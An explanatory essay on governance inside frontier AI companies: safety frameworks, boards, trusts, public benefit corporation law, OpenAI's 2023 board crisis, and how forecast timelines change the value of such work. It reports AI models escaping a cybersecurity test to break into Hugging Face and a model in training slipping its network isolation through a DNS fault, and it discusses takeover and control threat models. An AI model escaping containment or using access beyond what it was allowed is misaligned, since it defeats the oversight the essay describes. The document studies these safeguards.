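# Governance inside frontier AI companies as a lever for safety under short and long timelines

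## What is governance inside a frontier AI company, and what are timelines?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Internal governance means the structures, rules and people inside such a company that decide, or can stop, what it trains, uses and releases. Most large companies have boards, internal rules and some form of audit. These matter more at a frontier developer because its managers' decisions could injure people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that start at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

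Timelines are estimates of when AI will change civilisation on a large scale. Nobody knows the date, but it matters to people who fund work on these structures or are considering a career in it, because a reform that needs eight years to take effect does little good if the decisive events come in two.

### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, for example, divides the life of the company's models into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

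In the research stage, staff train and test the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It adopted this rule after its models escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The people nearest to a training run can act fastest. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past its network isolation because of a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address book, and gained limited access to the outside. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human responder began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then suspended training of its most advanced models for 11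 days and resumed on 1 October. It has since built a system named Control Room. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Control Room cuts off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if a research team has built no off-switch of its own. A responder on duty can plausibly halt a single run this way, but suspending all frontier training for 11 days is presumably a decision for executives, since it delays the products that depend on those runs.

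OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets rules for this stage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each area. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified what would meet the Critical standard.

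GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explained that the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did not end the project, and announced the designation together with the stronger safeguards under which it meant to release the model. This is consistent with the text of the framework, but it shows how much depends on the standard for resuming work after a halt, which the company itself writes.

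At internal deployment, OpenAI's employees start using the model for practical work. The model may now have access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies less on the sandbox and more on monitoring and on the model's alignment, meaning how closely it pursues the aims its makers intended. The public may hear of a model only after this stage has begun. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dates Anthropic's Mythos Preview to 7 April 2026 and its internal deployment to 24 February. During those six weeks, whatever limits Anthropic had set for itself were probably the main restraint on how people used the model.

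Before OpenAI deploys a model externally, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, examines whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group can recommend release, ask for further evaluation or call for stronger protections, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to OpenAI's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, citing an OpenAI blog post, that the committee can delay launches over safety concerns. A controlling owner rarely rules on a particular model. It influences training runs indirectly, by appointing the directors, who appoint the chief executive.

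OpenAI names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it kept from release because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. According to the same post, a safety review is compulsory at every stage, but the company's determinations only "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. How often the group or the board's committee sees a decision before it takes effect depends on the company's practice, which outsiders have little means of observing.

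### Four layers, and what lies outside them

Internal governance has four layers, and each can fail while the other three stand.

Owners and boards have the formal power to replace a company's leaders. At Anthropic, a trust elects part of the board. But directors depend on executives for most of what they know about the company, and they meet far less often than researchers launch training runs.

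Written commitments let staff and outsiders know in advance what ought to happen. The most important are safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which are published policies that specify which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A company can amend its own framework. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was doing so, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Amendments may tighten or loosen the rules, so knowing that a framework exists is of little use without knowing who can change it and how.

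Compliance checks establish whether the company follows its own written rules. Some are internal, such as monitoring teams and auditors who report to the board. Others are done by outsiders, who get access at the company's discretion. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its research was moving. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying it was proprietary.

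Employees carry out what the other layers decide. They can object, refuse a task, resign or speak in public, and a company that needs scarce researchers has reason to listen. But their position is less secure than a director's, because executives can reorganise a team at will. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a disputed case, in which the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

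Government regulation is outside all four layers because it binds a company whether or not its managers agree. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The company still treats its separate Preparedness Framework as the foundation, and that document includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could decide to drop those extra practices, but it would still be bound by the Californian statute.

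Technical safety research is also distinct from governance, though governance depends on it. For example, OpenAI's researchers study how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. Governance begins when a company requires that reliability to reach a certain level before a model leaves the sandbox, and decides who may waive the requirement when a launch is late.

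### Transformative AI and the spread of forecasts

A timeline is a person's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned. He picks this threshold because most plans for a good outcome need to produce results before the world passes it. His own timeline is a probability distribution with a median of 2038. It includes a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

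Some people who expect a shorter wait also give wide ranges. Ord reports Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress and disaster. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

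Kokotajlo's group has since revised its timelines substantially. In its report of 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

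All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. This is the same expert-level milestone that Kokotajlo was forecasting in Ord's account.

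Much of the change in the new figures rests on a report whose key data the public cannot inspect. The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which internal governance might produce, so a company that stopped training for safety reasons would not prove them wrong. Even readers who accept the direction of the change differ on its size. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

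*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey held in April and May, gives a much later date. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert answered 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80%, to account for the possibility that it doesn't happen this century, gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their even-odds date falls some time after 2050. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

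Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because these forecasts describe different events. Ord forecasts when AI will transform the world. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a certain capability will exist inside a company, possibly before anyone outside has used it. The institute's definition of AGI requires a product on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An automated researcher could exist for some time before any product met that definition.

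The rest is real disagreement, and the recent record counts against the slower forecasts. The institute's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts less so, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short record, though, and people who can predict the next benchmark result may not be able to predict a transformed economy. An earlier review of five groups of forecasters, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found that every group had shortened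 its estimates and that none seemed especially reliable.

Ord argues for a broad distribution because informed people disagree, and choosing a narrow range of years requires great confidence that one's peers are mistaken. Todd's results suggest that some of those peers deserve more weight than others, which is a reason to move probability towards earlier years but much less of a reason to settle on one year. The forecasters with the most detailed models keep revising them. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

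Planning around a single year can mislead a funder. Ord splits Kokotajlo's earlier distribution by American presidential term, which gives a 28% chance of transformative AI before January 2029, 35% in the four years after that, 13% between 2033 and 2037, and 24% later still. Suppose a funder is choosing between an emergency stop procedure for training runs, which a company could adopt within a year, and a school for AI auditors, whose first experienced graduates would start work in early 2033. A funder who plans for the median year, 2030, will reject the school as too late and see little urgency in the stop procedure. But under the full distribution, there is a 28% chance that the stop procedure will be needed before 2029, and a 37% chance that the auditors will be in post before transformative AI arrives. The choice also depends on leverage, the good each proposal would do if a given timeline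 turned out to be true. The November forecasts strengthen the case for the stop procedure and weaken the case for the school. The school may still merit funding, since a 35–65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028 leaves a 35–65% chance that it arrives in 2028 or later.

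## Why is this work judged useful whether transformative AI comes soon or late?

A stop procedure and a school for auditors are easy to compare, since the school is no use until its first graduates start work. Most work on internal governance has no such threshold. A clearer safety framework or a better-informed board probably does some good whenever transformative AI arrives, though how much may depend heavily on the date. A funder who wants to compare this work with something else needs two numbers for each timeline: the probability that it is the true one, and the leverage the work would have if it were. Multiplying each pair and adding up the products gives the expected value:

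EV = Σ P(t) × L(t)

P(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives at date t, and L(t) is the leverage of the work if it does. Most arguments about timelines are about P. In *What timelines to act on*, a 2026 post about priorities in AI safety, Delaney notes that people have paid far less attention to L, although a decision depends on both.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder can pay for either governance work inside companies or work on legislation. "Short" means transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, "medium" by about 2035 and "long" by about 2045. The payoffs are invented only to show how the formula behaves.

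| | Short | Medium | Long | EV at 30/40/30% | EV at 10/40/50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company governance | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Legislation | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

If short, medium and long timelines have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, company governance scores 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.0, slightly ahead of legislation at 3.8. Moving 20 percentage points from the short timeline to the long one puts legislation well ahead, at 4.6 against 3.2. If the medium timeline stays at 40%, legislation leads whenever the chance of a short timeline is below 27.5%. Two funders who agree about what companies and legislatures can achieve could therefore still spend their money differently because they disagree about timelines.

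Real forecasts fall on both sides of that threshold. Given these payoffs, someone who accepted Lifland and colleagues' November forecast would probably fund company governance, while someone who agreed with the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert would fund legislation.

### Three senses of "robust"

People who call work "robust to timelines" may mean only that it does more good than harm whenever AI arrives. Both rows of the table meet this standard because neither contains a negative number. A funder with one budget learns little from this, because many activities are better than nothing.

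They may instead be thinking of regret, which is how much less a choice achieved than the best available choice would have on the timeline that occurred. Funding company governance has a regret of 0 on the short timeline, 1 on the medium one and 3 on the long one. Funding legislation has a regret of 5 on the short timeline and 0 on the other two. Company governance therefore has the smaller worst-case regret, 3 against 5. This test appeals to people who distrust all the forecasts because it needs no probabilities, but it therefore gives a timeline with a 1% chance as much weight as one with a 60% chance.

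In the most demanding sense, work is useful on both short and long timelines if it has the best expected value under many probability distributions, so that people who disagree about dates could still agree to fund it. Company governance doesn't meet this standard in the example, because it has the best expected value at 30/40/30 but not at 10/40/50.

A funder can also split the money evenly. If half the money produces half the payoff, this yields 3.5, 4.5 and 3.5 on the three timelines. The expected value is 3.9 under both distributions, and the worst regret is 2.5, lower than for either option alone. In an essay for Forethought, Ord recommends something similar for the whole field, a portfolio that favours work suited to early arrival, when the world will be least prepared, but keeps some projects that need five years or more to produce results.

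All of this depends on the long-timeline payoff for company governance. Suppose it is -1 rather than 2, perhaps because legislators use company rules as an excuse to put off a statute. Company governance is then no longer positive on every timeline, and its worst-case regret rises to 6, compared with 5 for legislation. Its expected value drops to 3.1 at 30/40/30 and 1.7 at 10/40/50, both lower than legislation's. It is still the better choice if the chance of a short timeline is above about 36%, again holding the medium timeline at 40%. At 50/40/10, it scores 4.5 against 3.0. But someone who chose it for that reason would be betting on an early date and could not also claim that the work was robust.

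### The case for starting now

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (Brundage, 2022), Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, made an early argument that most of the actions people ought to take are the same across a reasonable range of timelines. He conceded that one year and 100 years would call for different plans. His list of actions included more rigorous risk assessment at developers, more coordination between them to avoid duplicating safety tests, and getting competent, well-intentioned people into companies and governments. Much of this work helps with both current and future models. For example, a careful risk assessment can prevent harm from today's model, and it also gives staff experience and sets norms that affect how the company handles the next one.

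This supports the claim that company governance helps on every timeline, but it doesn't show that it is the best use of money on any of them. Brundage put serious regulation on the same list and didn't rank the items. One reader replied that timelines matter a great deal for expensive projects, because doubling the chance of powerful AI within ten years can justify spending twice as much. Another, thinking about technical research, would scale up the most promising existing methods with five years left, look for new concepts with ten, and mentor people and build the field with 20.

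Governance work inside AI companies could be useful whether transformative AI comes soon or late, even if few individual projects would be useful in both cases. If transformative AI were two years away, a specialist inside a company might draft an emergency procedure and rehearse it with the people who would have to use it. If it were ten years away, the same specialist might do more good by training auditors.

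If timelines are short, this work is useful mainly because companies can act faster than legislatures. OpenAI took its frontier training runs off the live internet within about four months of the Hugging Face break-in. A new law usually takes longer than that to draft and pass, and longer still to take effect. In October 2024, Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that regulation left much of the decision-making in frontier AI to people at the companies. That is still partly true, even though California now has a transparency law.

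People inside a company can also influence its decisions more directly, a point that *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* makes about research. An outsider's idea helps only if the staff who handle the important system read it, find it good enough to change what they are doing, and use it. On short timelines, there may not be time for that. An insider has a manager whose job includes persuading the rest of the company, although the essay warns that this doesn't always work. The same probably applies to a new approval rule, except that a rule that delays a launch has more powerful opponents than a research idea does.

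Governments may be faster than the example assumes, because some can act without a new statute. Brundage thought that within a few years dozens of companies would have systems capable of causing catastrophe, which left little time to set up new institutions. So he was interested in what officials could do under existing legal authority and in how they would implement laws already passed, such as the EU's AI Act. In the example, raising the short-timeline payoff for legislation from 1 to 2 would be enough to reverse the ranking at 30/40/30, with legislation at 4.1 and company governance at 4.0.

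On longer timelines, the hope is that rules, trained staff and precedents accumulate. The blog Cold Takes advises AI companies to prepare early for difficult decisions by setting up their governance and shaping the expectations of employees and investors. A board is in a stronger position to delay a product if it warned investors years earlier that it might, because a company can't create that understanding in the week it needs it.

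But bad habits can accumulate too. Brundage told people considering a job at OpenAI that their actions could create positive or negative path dependencies, meaning early choices that are hard to undo later. If executives waive a safety rule several times, the waivers also become a precedent. And good habits inside a company matter little if another company has overtaken it by the time transformative AI arrives. Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world. By that reasoning, training a good auditor is a safer long-term investment than perfecting one company's committee structure, because the auditor can change employers.

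A project can do good even if transformative AI arrives before it is finished. *Enough about AI timelines*, a 2025 post, criticises people who count only what they will have completed by the median date, and suggests adding up a project's effects over its whole run. A monitoring team hired in 2027 may catch dangerous behaviour that year and the next, even if transformative AI arrives in 2029. Ord makes a similar calculation for a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had.

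The strongest argument for starting with company governance may be that people can redirect the work later. Delaney argues that switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline plans is easier than the reverse, because there will be time to think of a new strategy if AI turns out to be further off. In the fictional example, a funder might begin with company governance and switch to legislation once the short date has passed. If the late start lowers legislation's payoff from 5 to 4 on the medium and long timelines, the payoffs across the three timelines are 6, 4 and 4. With probabilities of 30/40/30, the expected value is 4.6, which is better than either pure strategy. At 10/40/50 it is 4.2, which is below the 4.6 for legislation but well above the 3.2 for staying with company governance.

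The result depends on how many points the late start loses. Delaney makes an exception for work whose steps must happen in sequence, such as building a movement and perhaps negotiating some kinds of international agreement. If a legislative campaign is like this and the late start loses three points, the payoffs become 6, 2 and 2. Switching then scores 3.2 and 2.4 under the two distributions, worse than either pure strategy in both cases. A funder who relies on switching should probably keep a small legislative programme going from the beginning.

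All these arguments assume that governance work inside a company does some good. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* defends this assumption for some roles, including designing policies for releasing systems safely. It holds that people in these roles can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is making the world more dangerous. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against joining a frontier developer. It predicts that no major developer will notice its safety efforts failing and stop scaling until it understands more, and that those who join will probably fail in the same way.

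If that prediction is right, company governance does almost nothing for safety, or makes it worse, on every timeline, and better forecasts would make no difference. OpenAI's suspension of training in September is weak evidence against the prediction. The company did stop, but 11 days is enough to fix a network fault and probably not enough to understand why a model tried to get out.

### Which timelines reward work inside companies?

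Delaney claims less for internal governance than Brundage did. He writes that it "can matter on very short timelines", whereas he thinks US government policy matters on nearly all timelines, and policy in China and middle powers matters more on medium and longer ones. He doesn't explain these judgments. His claim about internal governance doesn't imply that the work is useless later, but his post can't be cited as evidence that it is useful on longer timelines.

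Some of his reasons for planning around early dates apply to company governance. Few people take a near-term intelligence explosion seriously, so each of them has more influence. They can also predict the circumstances better, and in this case they know which companies to approach. His political argument is about legislation. If the Trump administration is unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules, planning for a later government may be more realistic. That makes legislative work less useful if AI comes soon, but doesn't affect a company's own rules.

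Delaney also considers how risk varies across timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely may still think the risk is concentrated in unusually short timelines. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 40% if AI arrives in the earliest fifth of that person's probability distribution over arrival dates and 10% otherwise. The earliest fifth contributes 0.2 × 40% = 8 percentage points of risk and the rest contributes 0.8 × 10% = 8, so half the total risk falls on timelines that have only a one-in-five chance of being true. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may instead focus on longer timelines, because humanity mostly survives in worlds where it had longer to prepare, and effort may count for more there.

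Delaney finds the reasons for acting on short timelines a bit stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's own timeline distribution. That date varies widely across forecasts. It falls between 2031 and 2038 (the median) for Ord, in early 2029 for Kokotajlo's older forecast, and before 2028 on Lifland and colleagues' November figures. Under this rule, Ord could start training auditors, but Lifland's group would have time for little beyond what a company can adopt within a year.

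Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, since in theory one should weigh an action's effects on every timeline. He also wants people to specialise, with employees of frontier developers concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. One reader asked for a more systematic comparison, using a grid with concrete interventions as rows, timelines as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell, to find out which actions are robust across timelines.

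Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) supplies part of what such a grid would need. In this research note from January, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Mia Taylor compare three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each scenario is and ask only about leverage, which they divide into two kinds:

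- The leverage of work against AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk, multiplied by how good the future would be if no takeover happened.
- The leverage of work to improve the future in other ways is the improvement it achieves, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover in the first place.

The first calculation requires estimating how good a future without a takeover would be in each scenario. Taylor and MacAskill simplify this to the chance of a near-best future and break it into four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps went well. Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Good-enough values are those that would converge on the right values after enough reflection.

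| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76 / 80 / 75% | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97 / 96 / 95% | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good-enough values | 57 / 65 / 55% | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of bargaining between values | 50 / 55 / 40% | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1% |
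| Published product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor both find that the future is most valuable in the 2035 scenario. Forethought summarises the advantage as 30–50% over 2027 and 55–90% over 2045. The 90% figure seems to rest on an arithmetic error. Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, which would reduce the advantage on her figures from 93% to about 75% but wouldn't change the order of the scenarios. MacAskill and Taylor put little weight on the numbers, and say they could have ranked the short timeline first with a slightly different model or on another day.

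Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. According to the note, well-informed researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition, but funders are less likely to, because a field short of skilled people can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two.

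Forethought concludes that work to prevent takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. Direct work favours the earlier part of that range, and funding the later part. Work to improve a takeover-free future probably has the most leverage if AI takes ten years or more to arrive. Counted from late 2026, the two-to-ten-year range begins in late 2028, after the 2027 arrival that Lifland's group now considers likely.

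Internal governance can help prevent AI takeover, for example through a rule that halts a dangerous training run. It can also improve the future even if the models never try to take over, for example through a board that can stop a chief executive from using them to seize power. For American companies, Taylor's own estimates suggest that this second task belongs with short timelines, although Forethought's general conclusion would place it with long ones. She puts the chance that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate every rival, at 85% in the 2027 scenario, 55% in 2035 and 35% in 2045. If the United States gains that advantage, she puts the risk of a coup at 22%, 10% and 7%. Multiplying the two gives a coup risk of about 19% in 2027, 5.5% in 2035 and 2.5% in 2045.

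The corresponding risk from China rises from about 5% to 15% and then 25%, and the boards of American companies can do little about it. There is therefore far more risk for checks on executives at those companies to prevent if AI comes soon. Some of the American risk involves officials rather than companies, and all these figures are guesses, but the American risk falls more than sevenfold, so the estimates could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion.

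According to the note, people concerned with safety will also probably have less influence over AI projects as time passes. Many now work at or with the leading companies. On longer timelines, the field will be more crowded, and a government may be running the main project or China may have taken the lead. Together with the coup estimates, this suggests that the value of company governance declines with time, as in the fictional example, but it doesn't establish whether that value stays above zero.

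Forethought suggests that direct work aimed at short timelines might also be useful if AI takes longer, because it builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems. The note adds that delaying some work for long timelines has drawbacks, which limits how far anyone should concentrate on the near term.

### Measures that are costly if AI comes late

Governance measures at AI companies range from mild to severe, and the mild ones are the easiest to defend on every timeline. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew this distinction in March 2025 in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. Until then he had advocated what he called "no regret" actions, which are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. They included building up third-party evaluation, helping governments monitor AI's effects on the economy, and investing more in security at frontier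 developers. He had come to worry that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and thought his list was almost certainly not enough in that case.

He then named three stronger measures that could help on short timelines but that people might regret on long ones. The first was security strict enough to make life very unpleasant for a developer's staff. It would reduce the risk of hacking and insider threats, but over a long period it would slow progress, and companies might abandon it in frustration. The second was a legal requirement for third parties to test models before deployment. This would add friction to development and might provoke a backlash like the one in 2024 over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The third was publicising or demonstrating specific misuses of AI. If the predicted harms did not appear, policymakers might ignore later warnings, and on any timeline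 the publicity or demonstration might prompt someone to attempt the misuse.

Clark lists security as a sensible investment at one level and as a gamble at a higher one. Other internal controls probably follow the same pattern. A company that expects transformative AI within two years may consider the 20% computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring a small expense. Over 15 years, that overhead would become one of the larger items in the budget, and each new group of executives would have a reason to cut it.

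A company can limit its regret over a wrong timeline forecast by tying expensive safeguards to what models can do rather than to a date. Safety frameworks are meant to do this through capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, so that a company bears most of the cost only once the danger is near. If AI progress stalls for a decade, the cost stays low, and if progress is fast, the safeguards take effect early without anyone having had to forecast the date. The company still has to prepare in advance, because it can't build strict security or train a response team in the days between a test result and a launch. That preparation is urgent if timelines are short. If they are long, its cost is modest, and much lower than that of running the full safeguards for years before any model requires them.

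## Can a board or a trust overrule the people who run the company?

Safeguards tied to capability thresholds still need someone to enforce them when the chief executive would rather launch. Under company law, this job falls to the board, which stockholders normally elect and which can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed that arrangement so that outside investors can't choose most of the board. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 but had to take him back within five days. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic's trust has never tried anything similar.

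### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it argued that directors of ordinary companies face pressure to put stockholders' financial interests first, even when a decision could hurt people who never dealt with the company. It attributed this pressure to the fact that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares.

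Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, offers an alternative called the public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. The benefit in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

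The duty is real, but it leaves directors a lot of discretion because the statute doesn't specify how much weight to give each interest. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the form as allowing directors to pursue the public benefit alongside profit. A board could defend a decision to delay a dangerous model against angry stockholders, but it would probably also comply with the duty if it released the model after weighing the risks.

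Public benefit corporation status matters most when one choice would clearly make shareholders more money. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right owner.

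Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and at a private company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore cut the minimum stake from about $22 billion of shares, at the offer price, to $2 million (about 24,000 shares), which a safety charity could afford.

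It would probably lose, though. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the matter, and didn't reach a result that no person of sound judgement would approve. A court might also take months to rule on a model that the company had already released.

Members of the public can't sue, because under the statute directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Without this limit, almost anyone could claim that a frontier developer's decisions affected them, and directors would face suits from people who wanted faster releases and from people who wanted slower ones. But the limit leaves the people a public benefit corporation is supposed to protect dependent on a stockholder to enforce the directors' duties.

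State attorneys general supervise charitable assets on the public's behalf and can go to court over them. OpenAI began as a charity, so two attorneys general had a say in its restructuring, whereas no official had a say in the design of Anthropic's governance.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on who served on the board. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 without getting a board seat.

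In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave no details. Four votes out of six were enough, and no investor had the legal power to reverse the decision.

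Pressure from employees and Microsoft reversed the board's dismissal of Altman. Many employees owned stakes in the subsidiary and were about to sell some of them in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Then Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing and had extensive rights to its technology, offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new research unit and said their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, including Sutskever, who regretted his vote to dismiss Altman. If the directors had stood by their decision, they would have risked losing most of the staff. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

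Some of this was due to bad preparation. The directors told Microsoft only minutes before the public announcement, went through two interim chief executives in three days, and gave employees almost no evidence against Altman. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If employees had heard this on the first day, some might have hesitated.

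But a better explanation would have left the share sale and Microsoft's offer in place, so it might only have given the board more time. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, found that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

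### The attorneys general set conditions

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it decided to keep the non-profit in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

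A 26% stake would not normally bring control. The Foundation's control comes from terms that the attorneys general obtained in return for not opposing the deal:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which stays with the Foundation, can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company would otherwise be free to go ahead.
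- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings.
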